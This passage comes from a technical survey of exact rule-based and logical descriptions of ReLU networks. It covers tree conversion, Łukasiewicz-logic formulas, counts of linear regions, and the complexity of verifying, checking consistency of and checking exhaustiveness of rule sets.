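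The graphs support arithmetic, so we can use them to compare networks. To subtract one network from another, we attach a copy of the second graph to every leaf of the first and subtract the second graph's formula from the first's at the end of each path. For example, we can subtract ReLU(x) from the rival found earlier, 1.5·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.5·ReLU(x − 1). The difference is 0.5x from 0 to 0.5, 0.5 − 0.5x from 0.5 to 1, and 0 elsewhere, so the two networks disagree only between 0 and 1, and by at most 0.25. Schlüter and colleagues note that these operations take exponential effort in the worst case.

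### RENTT and the patterns that data reach

A complete tree has one level for each hidden unit, and its number of leaves can double with every unit, reaching about a billion at 30 units. In November 2025, Monke and colleagues introduced RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), which avoids this growth by building only the branches that a given set of inputs reaches. It runs the inputs through the network layer by layer and creates nodes only for the partial activation patterns that occur.

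They compared RENTT with EC-DT on classifiers for three small data sets, about irises, diabetes and cars. They trained ten networks of each size and fitted power laws to the results for the larger ones. In the following table, s is the number of hidden units:

| | RENTT | EC-DT |
|---|---|---|
| Running time grows like | s^1.3 to s^1.5 | s^18.9 to s^19.0 |
| Memory grows like | s^1.7 to s^1.9 | s^8.6 to s^8.7 |
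| Projected time for 10,000 units | 3 to 30 minutes | more than 10^57 seconds |
| Projected memory for 10,000 units | 31 to 630 GB | more than 10^23 GB |

The last two rows extend the fitted lines far beyond what the researchers could run. Their workstation's 96 GB of memory was too little for EC-DT on larger networks. An exponent of 19 also suggests that EC-DT's running time does not follow a power law. A quantity that doubles with every added unit looks, near s units, like a power law with exponent 0.69·s, which is 19 at about 27 units. If EC-DT's running time doubles with every added unit, the projection for 10,000 units is far too low.

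RENTT's tree grows slowly mainly because the data set limits its size. In a data set of K inputs, at most K patterns can occur, so the tree has at most K leaves and at most K nodes on any level, however many patterns are possible. The iris data set has 150 flowers, so its tree has at most 150 leaves. Larger networks mainly add levels and make the matrices at the nodes bigger. Memory remains the main bottleneck, and Monke and colleagues expect difficulties with more complex networks and data, such as images.

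The resulting tree is exact only for inputs that follow one of its branches. Monke and colleagues report that its outputs match the network's up to machine precision, but they used both the training and the test data to decide which branches to keep, so every test input was guaranteed a path. The tree has no leaf for an input whose activation pattern did not occur in that data.

Suppose every data point in the worked example has both inputs strictly between 0 and 1, and the points lie on both sides of the line x1 + x2 = 1. Only two of the seven patterns occur, so the tree yields two rules, which apply only when both inputs are positive: the output is 0 if x1 + x2 ≤ 1, and x1 + x2 − 1 otherwise. Both rules are true of the network, but they don't cover the other three quarters of the plane, including (2, −3), where the network outputs 1. Infinitely many other networks therefore also obey them.

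Monke and colleagues describe two remedies. One is to add missing branches when new inputs arrive, which requires keeping the original network in memory. The other is to remove only the patterns that no input can produce, as step 4 of the conversion does. This makes the tree exact everywhere but takes significantly more time and memory. The choice affects what we can conclude from a small tree. In their experiments, the conversion reduced some nonlinear networks to a single linear formula. They take this as a sign that those networks were more complex than the data required, but the networks may still be nonlinear where there are no data.

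RENTT also extends the theory beyond plain ReLU networks. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter across an image, is a weighted sum with many repeated and zero weights, so the same conversion applies. A max-pooling layer outputs the largest value in each patch of its input, which requires comparing every pair of values, or six comparisons for a patch of four. A recurrent network needs a tree level for each unit at every time step. Other piecewise linear activation functions work too, with one branch per piece. Smooth functions in the hidden layers, such as tanh, first need a piecewise linear approximation, so the result is inexact. The published program handles only fully connected networks. Even for these, Monke and colleagues consider the trees too complex to read directly, since each test can involve every input.

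### One formula instead of many rules

Affine rules are not the only exact finite description. On the unit cube, where every input lies between 0 and 1, a single formula of Łukasiewicz logic can describe a whole network. This logic allows any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and its basic operations are sums clipped to that range:

- **Negation:** ¬x = 1 − x
- **Strong disjunction:** x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y)
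- **Strong conjunction:** x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1)

If all truth values are 0 or 1, these operations are the ordinary "not", "or" and "and". They behave differently for values in between. For example, ½ ⊙ ½ = 0, so combining two half-true statements with ⊙ gives a false one.

Each operation is a small ReLU network, since x ⊙ y = ReLU(x + y − 1) and x ⊕ y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). On the unit square, the worked example has ReLU(x1) = x1 and ReLU(x2) = x2, so the network computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and the formula x1 ⊙ x2 describes it completely. Like the conclusion of an affine rule, this formula contains the input variables, so Wurm's theorem does not exclude it.

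McNaughton proved in 1951 that a function from the unit cube to the interval from 0 to 1 has such a formula if and only if it is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces with integer coefficients. Every ReLU network with integer weights and biases meets this condition if its outputs on the cube stay between 0 and 1.

Zhang and Bölcskei use an algorithm from their earlier work to extract the formula in three steps. They begin by replacing each ReLU with clipped units, which compute σ(z) = min(1, max(0, z)). Because the inputs are bounded, so is every weighted sum in the network. If z never exceeds the whole number L, then

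ReLU(z) = σ(z) + σ(z − 1) + … + σ(z − L + 1).

For example, if x is between 0 and 1, then ReLU(2x) = σ(2x) + σ(2x − 1). At x = 0.75, this gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

They then turn each clipped unit into a formula by reducing its weights one at a time. If x1 has a positive weight in z, let z′ = z − x1. The identity

σ(z) = (σ(z′) ⊕ x1) ⊙ σ(z′ + 1)

expresses the unit through two others in which the weight of x1 is smaller by 1. If the weight is negative, σ(z) = ¬σ(1 − z) reverses its sign first. The process stops when a sum is at most 0 everywhere on the cube, which gives the constant 0, or at least 1 everywhere, which gives the constant 1.

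Take the unit σ(x1 + x2 + x3 − 1). If all inputs are 0 or 1, it outputs 1 exactly when at least two of them are 1, which is an M-of-N condition. Removing x1 leaves z′ = x2 + x3 − 1, so σ(z′) = x2 ⊙ x3 and σ(z′ + 1) = x2 ⊕ x3. The formula is

((x2 ⊙ x3) ⊕ x1) ⊙ (x2 ⊕ x3).

The formula is also correct for inputs between 0 and 1. For example, if all three inputs are ½, the unit outputs ½. The first bracket in the formula is 0 ⊕ ½ = ½ and the second is 1, so the formula also gives ½ ⊙ 1 = ½.

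The last step substitutes the formulas of earlier units into those of later ones until only the network's inputs remain.

### Linking all networks that compute the same function

Łukasiewicz logic also has a finite list of axioms for rewriting formulas, such as x ⊙ ¬x = 0 and (x ⊙ y) ⊙ z = x ⊙ (y ⊙ z). In the late 1950s, Chang proved that these axioms are complete, meaning that if two formulas have the same value at every input, finitely many applications of the axioms turn one into the other.

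Zhang and Bölcskei extend this result to ReLU networks. Given two networks that compute the same function on the unit cube, they extract a formula from the first, rewrite it with the axioms, and build the second network from the result. They store each formula as a graph that follows the network's layers, because a plain string would lose the architecture. In one of their examples, two networks with different structures both compute max(0, 6x − 5) and both yield the string x ⊙ x ⊙ x ⊙ x ⊙ x ⊙ x.

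The axiom (x ⊙ y) ⊙ z = x ⊙ (y ⊙ z) links these two networks:

- ReLU(ReLU(x + y − 1) + z − 1)
- ReLU(x + ReLU(y + z − 1) − 1)

Both compute max(0, x + y + z − 2) on the unit cube, but they can differ outside it. For example, at x = 2, y = −2 and z = 1, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. The axioms therefore link networks that agree on the cube, even if they differ elsewhere.

The main theorem requires integer weights and biases, inputs in the unit cube, and an output between 0 and 1. It also excludes networks with superfluous parts. Every hidden unit must be on for some inputs in the cube and off for others, no two units in a layer may compute the same thing, and the output must depend on at least one hidden unit.

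Trained networks rarely have integer weights, but extensions of the logic allow other weights. For rational weights, Zhang and Bölcskei add division by whole numbers. For example, the unit σ(½x1 + ½x2 − ½) becomes (x1 ⊙ x2)/2. For real weights, they add multiplication by any number from 0 to 1. Each extended logic has its own complete list of axioms, so the same argument links all networks that compute the same function.

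The restriction to a cube still allows any bounded range, because we can rescale the range to fit. Suppose we only need ReLU(x) for inputs from −2 to 2. We can set t = (x + 2)/4, which runs from 0 to 1, and halve the output so that it does too. Then ReLU(x)/2 = ReLU(4t − 2)/2 = ReLU(2t − 1), which is t ⊙ t. This kind of rescaling can't cover the whole real line, where ReLU(x) is unbounded, but affine rules can.

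If only finitely many inputs matter, more networks count as equal and the logic needs more axioms. For example, x ⊙ x = x becomes an axiom when the only inputs are 0 and 1, although it is false on the whole interval, since ½ ⊙ ½ = 0.

### Training a network to be a formula

A formula extracted from a large trained network can be very long. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* addresses this by changing the training so that the weights end up at −1, 0 or 1. A clipped unit with p positive and n negative weights of this kind is a single conjunction of its inputs if its bias is 1 − p, and a single disjunction if its bias is n. In both cases, every input with a negative weight is negated.

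The paper adds residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The unit that performs the addition has two inputs of weight 1, so a bias of −1 makes it a conjunction and a bias of 0 makes it a disjunction, whatever the rest of the layer does. The other units still have to reach suitable weights through training. With one training method, the weights settled at whole numbers in all ten runs on MONK-3, a small artificial benchmark, but in only six of ten on a mushroom data set and in none on a breast cancer data set. Two other methods always produce weights of −1, 0 or 1, but often with a bias that makes the unit neither a conjunction nor a disjunction.

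One run on MONK-3 gave the formula ¬(body shape ⊕ jacket colour), which classified 97.2% of the test examples correctly. Average accuracy over all ten runs was 71.4%. The formula is exact only for inputs of 0 and 1, although the paper calls it exact without that restriction. The network computes y = body shape ⊕ jacket colour, then y ⊙ y, then negates the result. The printed formula omits y ⊙ y, which makes no difference if y is 0 or 1. At y = ½, the network outputs 1 but the formula gives ½.

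According to the paper, this is the only formula in its experiments that needed no approximation. But a second formula, for heart disease, also seems to have needed none, because all three units behind it have the bias required for a conjunction. It uses five of the 22 inputs and classified 85% of 61 test patients correctly.

When a unit fits neither pattern, the method splits it into a tree of two-input units and keeps the tree whose outputs are closest to the original unit's on a finite grid of inputs. The formula is then an approximation. For example, σ(x1 + x2 + x3 − 1) fits neither pattern because its bias would have to be −2 for a conjunction or 0 for a disjunction. It has the exact formula derived above, but the method can't find it because that formula uses x2 and x3 twice, and the method's trees use each input only once. Zhang and Bölcskei's extraction would give an exact formula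 for every clipped unit with integer weights, though usually a longer one.

Rounding the weights is a separate source of error, because the formula then describes the rounded network, which may compute a different function from the trained network. Rounding keeps the formula short. It isn't needed for exactness either, since the logic with real multiplication can express the original weights.

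## How many regions there are, and so how many rules

A finite list of affine rules can still be far too long to write down. The shortest exact list has one rule for each affine formula that the network computes on a set of inputs with positive volume. Each of these formulas needs its own rule because a rule contains only one formula, and we can merge any rules that share a formula. The network computes a single formula within each activation region, so the shortest list has at most as many rules as there are activation regions.

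### One hidden layer

Take a network with n inputs and one hidden layer of m units. Each unit switches between on and off where its weighted sum w·x + b is zero. These inputs form a hyperplane, which is a line if n = 2, so the activation regions are the pieces into which m hyperplanes cut the input space. There are at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

pieces, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of m.

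To see why, call the maximum r(m, n) and add the hyperplanes one at a time. The last hyperplane is itself a space of dimension n − 1, and the other m − 1 hyperplanes cut it into at most r(m − 1, n − 1) pieces. Each of these pieces splits one existing region in two, so

r(m, n) = r(m − 1, n) + r(m − 1, n − 1).

The sum above satisfies the same equation because C(m, j) = C(m − 1, j) + C(m − 1, j − 1). The sum and the region count also both equal 1 when m or n is 0.

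For three units and two inputs, the bound is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. One line divides the plane into two regions, and a second line that crosses it makes four. A third line crosses the other two, which cut it into three pieces. Each piece splits an existing region in two, so the third line adds three regions. Three units have eight conceivable activation patterns, but the central triangle's pattern with every unit's state reversed never occurs.

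For 100 units and ten inputs, the bound is about 1.94 × 10^13 regions. Randomly chosen weights and biases reach it, because no two of the resulting hyperplanes are parallel and no more than ten meet at any point. The network is specified by 1,201 weights and biases, but reading its rules at one per second would take about 615,000 years.

Some networks need that many rules. If the output is the sum of the hidden units, two regions with different sets of active units, I and J, always have different formulas. If the formulas were the same, the weighted sums of the units only in I would have the same total at every input as those of the units only in J. But at a point inside the region of I, the units only in I have positive sums and the units only in J have negative ones, so the totals differ. Stargalla and colleagues use this argument for networks without biases, but it also works with biases.

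The individual rules are fairly short. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that for almost all weights, an activation region has on average at most 2n sides, where n is the number of inputs, however wide or deep the network is. With ten inputs, a premise therefore needs at most 20 inequalities on average. In the example with three lines, each line has three pieces and each piece borders two regions, which gives 18 sides for seven regions, or about 2.6 each. But the regions that matter most may have longer premises, since in three networks trained on house prices and images, the regions containing training data tended to have more than 2n sides.

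### Folding the input with depth

Depth can make the list grow much faster. The tent map

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

uses two hidden units. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Now feed the output into a second copy. While x goes from 0 to 0.5, T(x) covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) rises and falls once. While x goes from 0.5 to 1, T(x) covers the same range backwards, so T(T(x)) rises and falls again. On this interval, N(x) = T(T(x)) needs four rules:

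- if 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.25, then N(x) = 4x
- if 0.25 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, then N(x) = 2 − 4x
- if 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.75, then N(x) = 4x − 2
- if 0.75 ≤ x ≤ 1, then N(x) = 4 − 4x

Each further layer doubles the number of pieces, so k layers give 2^k. No two pieces lie on the same line, so we cannot merge any of them. A network with 20 such layers has 40 hidden units and needs 1,048,576 affine rules for inputs between 0 and 1, plus one rule for all other inputs, where the output is 0. A network with a single hidden layer would need at least 1,048,575 units to compute the same function.

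The network itself is a short description, with 121 weights and biases, and "apply T twenty times" is shorter still. The list is long only because every rule has to go directly from the input to the output. If rules can also refer to the hidden units, two per unit are enough: "if z > 0, the unit outputs z" and "if z ≤ 0, the unit outputs 0". That makes 80 rules, plus one for the output layer. But this list only restates the network, and we still have to work through all 20 layers to find the output for a given x.

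### Limits for deep networks in general

For inputs along a straight line, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, prove that a network with layers of m1, m2, …, mL units has at most

(m1 + 1)·(m2 + 1)·…·(mL + 1)

linear pieces. On any piece that the earlier layers have produced, the weighted sum of each unit in the next layer is linear and crosses zero at most once. So a layer of m units cuts each piece into at most m + 1. The bound for the tent network is 3^20, or about 3.5 billion.

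The same reasoning works for n inputs. Inside an activation region of the earlier layers, each unit in the next layer switches along a single hyperplane. A layer of m units therefore cuts each region into at most r(m, n) parts, and the product of these numbers over the layers bounds the total number of regions. With two inputs and three layers of 32 units, the bound is 529^3, or about 148 million. A single layer of 96 units has at most 4,657 regions.

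This product can be far too high when layers are narrow. Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, describe a bottleneck effect: when few units in a layer are on, its outputs vary in few dimensions, so later layers can divide the region into fewer parts. Suppose a network has 20 inputs and two layers of ten units. Where k units of the first layer are on, the second layer receives only k varying numbers, so it can make at most r(10, k) parts. Summing over all 2^10 patterns of the first layer gives a limit of 616,666 regions. A shallow network with the same inputs and one layer of 20 units can have more, up to 2^20 = 1,048,576.

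*A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions of Ternary ReLU* (2025) restates a 2014 result by Montúfar and co-workers, who constructed deep networks with n inputs and k hidden layers that have p^(n·k) regions, where p is the number of parts into which each layer folds each input. For p = 2, we can build such a network by running one tent network per input side by side. With two inputs, 20 layers of four units and two outputs, this divides the unit square into 2^40 squares, each with its own formula, so the list needs about 1.1 trillion rules. For a fixed number of inputs, the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

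### Typical networks have far fewer regions

These constructions need carefully chosen weights. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick asked in 2019 how many regions a network has on average when its weights and biases are random. For s hidden units and n inputs, with s at least n, they proved that a sufficiently large cube of inputs contains on average at most

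(c·s)^n / n!

activation regions per unit of volume. The constant c depends on how steep the units' functions are and how tightly the biases cluster, but the formula contains no separate term for depth. They also argued, without proving it, that the total should be about s^n/n!, which is roughly the number for one hidden layer of s units.

A unit creates many regions only if its weighted sum crosses zero many times. In the last layer of the tent network, the sum T(…T(x)…) − 0.5 crosses zero 524,288 times, rising and falling with a slope of about half a million. A random network is unlikely to have slopes that steep, or to have gentler zigzags with every bias set so that they cross zero.

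For a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units, the estimate is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The networks tested had close to that number before training, and training changed it little. When networks memorised random labels for points in the plane, the number of regions grew by only a small factor. Training failed on the largest set of points.

The theorem bounds an average, so a particular network can still have many regions, and nothing guarantees that c stays moderate during training. The experiments counted regions only along lines and in two-dimensional slices of the input space. When a network has fewer hidden units than inputs, the bound is 2^s per unit of volume, which is no better than counting every possible pattern. For 96 units and images of 784 pixels, that is 2^96, or about 7.9 × 10^28, per unit of volume.

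Later measurements cover whole input spaces, though only small ones. Gaines and Bi trained networks to separate three clusters of points with five coordinates and then enumerated every region. The table compares their averages for layers of 16 units with the formula for one layer of the same total size and with the product bound:

| Hidden layers | Regions found | One layer with as many units | Product bound |
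|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,885 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 269,000 | 242,825 | 47 million |
| 3 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million | 3.3 × 10^11 |
| 4 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million | 2.2 × 10^15 |

This strongly supports the 2019 estimate, because the total number of units predicts the count fairly well and the product bound is far off. But a network with five inputs and 64 hidden units still has five million rules, far more than anyone could read. For a house-price network with eight inputs and 128 hidden units, the researchers stopped after eight million regions. The one-layer formula gives about 1.5 trillion regions for that size, so they may have seen only a tiny fraction.

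Qi and colleagues counted the regions in the input square from −1 to 1 as they trained networks with three layers of 32 units. Every network started with about 1,150 regions. After 50,000 passes through the data, a network trained on 500 randomly labeled points had 4,229 regions, while one trained on 10,000 such points had 41. The second network had failed to form a useful boundary between the classes, so a short rule list can be a sign of failed training.

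They also tested whether training finds deep solutions that use few units, like the tent network. The target functions had one input and a known number of linear pieces, and the networks had three equally wide hidden layers. For eight pieces, the product bound requires at least three hidden units, but the smallest network that learned the function had 150. No network learned a function with 24 or 32 pieces to within the permitted error of 0.02, even with 192 units. This shows a limit of the training method, since much smaller networks can compute these functions.

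The number of regions also depends on the network's architecture. In *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, Joyce and Verschelde (2025) compared random networks with and without connections that skip a layer. In networks with six layers of five units, these connections raised the average number of regions from 118 to 207.

In a second experiment, they recorded the activation patterns of all training images and checked how many test images had one of those patterns. This shows how many new images a rule list would cover if, like RENTT's, it included only the patterns found in a data set. For handwritten digits, 93% of test images had a recorded pattern with three layers of 16 units, and 32% did with layers of 32. For greyscale photographs of objects and layers of 32 units, only about 7 in 10,000 did, even with 50,000 training images, so the list would have covered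 almost none of the new photographs. These networks were small and classified only 39% of the photographs correctly.

### Six definitions of a linear region

These studies mostly count activation regions, which may outnumber the rules. In an extreme case, a network that computes the 20-layer tent function twice and subtracts one copy from the other has a huge number of activation regions, but one rule, "N(x) = 0", describes it completely. Such cancellation is rare when weights are random. Hanin and Rolnick show that, with random weights, most activation regions have different formulas from their neighbours.

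The six definitions that Stargalla and colleagues collected differ on exactly this kind of question. One of their examples is a network with two hidden layers of three units that computes

N(x1, x2) = max(−x2, min(0, −x1)).

| Definition | What counts as one region | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation region | An activation region with positive volume | 5 |
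| Convex region | A piece in the smallest division into convex polyhedra that meet face to face, with one formula on each | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest connected open set with one formula | 3 |
| Closed connected region | A largest connected closed set with positive volume and one formula | 3 |
| Affine region | A largest set with positive volume and one formula, connected or not | 3 |

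Two of the seven activation regions are the left and right halves of the line x2 = 0, which have no area. The other five follow only three different formulas:

- if x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≥ 0, then N(x) = 0
- if x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ x1, then N(x) = −x1
- if x2 ≤ 0, or x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≤ x1, then N(x) = −x2

The last premise describes a wedge with an angle of 225 degrees. It is not convex, so the convex definition has to split it.

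The three definitions agree here but can differ for other functions. The function ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) is 0 in two opposite quadrants. These quadrants touch only at the origin, so they form one connected region only if we include their boundaries. In total, the function has six open connected regions and five closed ones. Our linear regions are the closed connected kind.

If premises may contain "or", each affine region needs only one affine rule, so three rules were enough for the earlier function with two flat parts, which has four linear regions but only three affine ones. If each premise must be a single list of inequalities that all hold, we may need more rules, but never more than the number of convex regions. The example in the table then needs four rules.

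Allowing "or" in rules reduces the number needed only to a limited extent. Stargalla and colleagues cite a result by Zanotti that a function with R affine regions and n inputs has at most on the order of R^(n + 1) open connected regions. With two inputs, for instance, a function with a billion open connected regions has at least on the order of a thousand affine regions.

### Counting the regions of a given network

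For one hidden layer with hyperplanes in general position, the formula gives the number of regions. Counting them is much harder when the hyperplanes are in special positions. For example, the three units ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x3) and ReLU(x1 − x3) make six regions, one for each order of the three inputs, because that order alone determines which units are on. Three planes in general position would make eight.

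Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, study when small changes to the weights leave the set of patterns the same. For one hidden layer without biases, the set stays the same exactly when every group of r units has linearly independent weight vectors, where r is the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of hidden units. The weight vectors of our three units are dependent because the first two add up to the third, so a tiny change can raise the number of patterns from six to eight. For almost all weights, at any depth, small changes don't alter the set of patterns.

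An algorithm for all networks must also handle the exceptions. When each unit compares two inputs, we can draw a graph with one node per input and an edge between each pair compared. Each region then corresponds to one way to direct every edge without creating a cycle. Linial proved that counting these ways is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula. Stargalla and colleagues conclude that counting regions is #P-hard for one hidden layer under all six definitions. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no algorithm can count the regions in polynomial time.

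A simpler question is whether a single affine rule is enough for the whole network. With one hidden layer, we can answer it quickly by grouping the units that switch along the same hyperplane and checking whether their bends cancel, as they do in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. With two hidden layers, it is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be made true.

The proof turns a formula into a network. Take "not x1, and x1 or x2", whose only solution is x1 = 0, x2 = 1. Let d(t) be the distance from t to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and let

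N(x) = ReLU(1/3 − d(x1) − d(x2) − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)).

The two d terms make the output 0 except near points whose coordinates are 0 or 1. ReLU(x1) is the penalty for violating "not x1", and ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) is the penalty for violating "x1 or x2". At (0, 1), both penalties are 0 and the output is 1/3. Near the other three corners, at least one penalty is large enough to make the output 0. For a formula with no solutions, the same construction gives a network that outputs 0 everywhere and needs only one rule.

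Even estimating the number of regions roughly can be computationally hard. With three or more hidden layers, a similar construction gives a network with n inputs, one for each variable in the formula. The network has one region if the formula has no solution and at least 2^n + 1 if it has one. For 20 variables, that is the difference between one region and more than a million. A polynomial-time algorithm that could always distinguish the two cases would determine whether any such formula has a solution, which would imply P = NP. With two hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result. These results cover the last four definitions in the table, including affine regions. For one hidden layer, nobody knows whether a good approximation is possible in polynomial time.

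Time is a bigger obstacle than memory when counting activation regions. A program can go through all 2^s patterns one at a time, use linear programming to test whether each occurs, and store only a running total. To count proper activation regions, it must also test whether each region has positive volume.

Affine regions are harder to count because several patterns may share a formula, and a list of the formulas already counted could be exponentially long. Stargalla and colleagues avoid the list by looping over possible formulas. There are finitely many of these because the sizes of the weights limit the numerators and denominators of a formula's coefficients. For each formula, the program searches the patterns for a region of positive volume with that formula and adds 1 to the count if it finds any. This computes the minimum number of affine rules in polynomial space but exponential time.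 For convex regions, it remains open whether any finite algorithm exists.

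## How hard it is to check a rule set

Every known method of checking a rule can take exponential time in the worst case, even though checking does not require a list of the network's regions. Checking can mean determining whether a rule holds for a given network (verification), whether any ReLU network obeys a set of rules (consistency), or whether the set fixes the output at every input (exhaustiveness).

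A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in co-NP if every "no" answer has one. A co-NP-complete question is in co-NP and at least as hard as every other question there, so no polynomial-time method can answer it unless P = NP.

Wurm's 2025 paper gives these results for ReLU networks:

| Kind of rule | Verification | Consistency | Exhaustiveness |
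|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional, oblique, M-of-N | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard | co-NP-hard |
| Monotonicity | co-NP-complete | always consistent | never exhaustive |

"Co-NP-hard" means at least as hard as everything in co-NP, and possibly harder.

### Verifying a rule

A false rule has a short disproof. Take the network N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and the rule "if x1 ≥ 1 and x2 ≥ 1, then N(x) ≥ 2". The disproof says that the hidden unit is on, that both inequalities in the premise hold, and that N(x) ≥ 2 fails. With the unit on, N(x) = x1 + x2 − 1, so we need an input with

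x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≥ 1, x1 + x2 − 1 > 0 and x1 + x2 − 1 < 2.

Linear programming finds a counterexample, such as (1, 1), where the output is 1. For a larger network, the disproof specifies the whole activation pattern and which of the rule's inequalities hold. These conditions are all linear, so this is still one linear programme. An M-of-N rule does not need to be expanded, because we can count the conditions that hold. Affine rules work too, since "N(x) is greater than Wx + b" is a linear condition within one activation pattern.

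The disproof names the activation pattern rather than the violating input itself. The theory of linear programming then guarantees that some violating input has few enough digits to write down. A well-known 2017 proof by Katz and co-workers named the input instead. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) pointed out that this proof did not show that such a short input exists.

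Finding the right pattern is the hard part. Wurm shows this with a network that encodes a logical formula. Take the formula from the last section, "not x1, and x1 or x2", whose only solution is x1 = 0, x2 = 1. Let clip(z) be z limited to the range from 0 to 1. The value clip(2·x1 − 1) stands for "x1 is true" and clip(1 − 2·x1) for "x1 is false", and at most one of them is positive. The network is

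N(x) = ReLU(clip(1 − 2·x1) + clip(clip(2·x1 − 1) + clip(2·x2 − 1)) − 1).

The first term represents "not x1" and the second "x1 or x2". At (0, 1) both are 1, so the output is 1. For any other input, we round each coordinate to 1 if it is above ½ and to 0 otherwise. If the rounded input does not satisfy the formula, at least one term is 0 and the other is at most 1, so the output is 0.

If the formula has q clauses, the network adds q terms and subtracts q − 1. The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, then N(x) < 1" therefore holds exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast method for verifying rules could also be used to tell quickly whether any such formula has a solution. The rule is simple, so the difficulty comes from the network.

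This network outputs 0 everywhere if the formula has no solution. Otherwise, it outputs 1 at a solution and 0 where every input is ½. Wurm uses a network of this type in his 2026 paper to prove that deciding whether a ReLU network is constant is co-NP-complete. Finitely many value rules can determine only constant networks, so it is hard even to recognise which networks they can determine.

### Restrictions that do not help

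Much simpler networks are still hard to check. Sälzer and Lange prove hardness for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, prove it for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four units per layer, provided the network can have many layers. They encode a truth assignment in the base-4 digits of that input, using only 1 and 3. Omitting 0 and 2 leaves gaps between the valid inputs, so a continuous function can tell the digits apart. With one unit per layer, verification takes polynomial time. The cases of two and three units remain open.

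If the number of inputs and the number of layers are both fixed, a program can go through all linear regions in polynomial time, but the exponent grows with both numbers. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this brute-force method is essentially the best possible in the worst case if a standard conjecture about logical formulas is true.

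Finite precision allows value rules to determine a network, but it does not make them easy to verify. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that deciding whether any input violates a linear specification remains NP-complete in fixed-precision arithmetic.

Exact verification can be hard even when the weights are not finely tuned. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and bias. The starting networks encode formulas with m clauses. Their maximum output is m/3 if all clauses can be true together, and at most 0.3m if at least a tenth of them must fail. This gap grows in proportion to m, and the noise is very unlikely to close it. So no exact method can have polynomial expected running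 time on the noisy versions of every network, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. The theorem concerns the worst choice of starting network and does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports a test on six trained image classifiers. One benchmark's designer ran the competition's winning verifier on 60,000 questions about whether small changes to the pixels of one image could change its class. The verifier left 2,994 questions (5%) undecided after 1,000 seconds each, and the share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across networks. The classifiers were specially trained to be robust, and each question covered only a tiny box around one image. An extracted rule usually covers a much larger region, so the undecided share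 would probably be higher for rules.

The competition also includes affine rules with a margin of error. In one benchmark, the output of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft must stay close to a given linear formula in each region. The designers use the conversion described earlier to check these rules as value rules about a larger network that also outputs its inputs.

When two verifiers disagree, the organisers ask for the violating input and run the network on it. It is harder to confirm that a rule holds. If every true rule had a short proof, NP and co-NP would be equal, which most researchers doubt. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a violating input. The winner gave one. Accepting that a rule holds therefore depends partly on trusting the software, and Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term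 goal.

### Consistency

For consistency, there is no network to examine, and the difficulty can come from the premises alone. Let S be a logical formula, and round each input as before. Consider two rules:

- for every x, N(x) = 0
- if S holds of the rounded input, then N(x) = 1

If S has a solution, the rules require the output to be both 0 and 1 at that solution, so no network satisfies them. If S has no solution, the second rule never applies, and the constant 0 satisfies both rules. The set is therefore consistent exactly when S has no solution, which makes checking consistency co-NP-hard. This is a slightly simpler form of Wurm's reduction. The premises are propositional. For the formula above, the second premise is "x1 ≤ ½, and x1 > ½ or x2 > ½".

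It is easy to show that a rule set is consistent when its premises describe sets a positive distance apart and every conclusion permits at least one output. Wurm points out that a network can then output one permitted value on each set and change gradually in between. In the hard cases, the sets overlap or touch.

### Exhaustiveness

Wurm's proof that exhaustiveness is co-NP-hard needs a small repair. For each corner of the unit cube where S fails, his rules require the output 0 on the box that extends from that corner by 1 in every coordinate. These boxes all lie in the cube from 0 to 2, so no rule covers an input such as (3, 3). The rule set is therefore not exhaustive even when S has no solution, but the proof requires it to be exhaustive in that case.

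Rounding covers the whole input space, and a single rule is then enough:

- if S fails on the rounded input, then N(x) = 0

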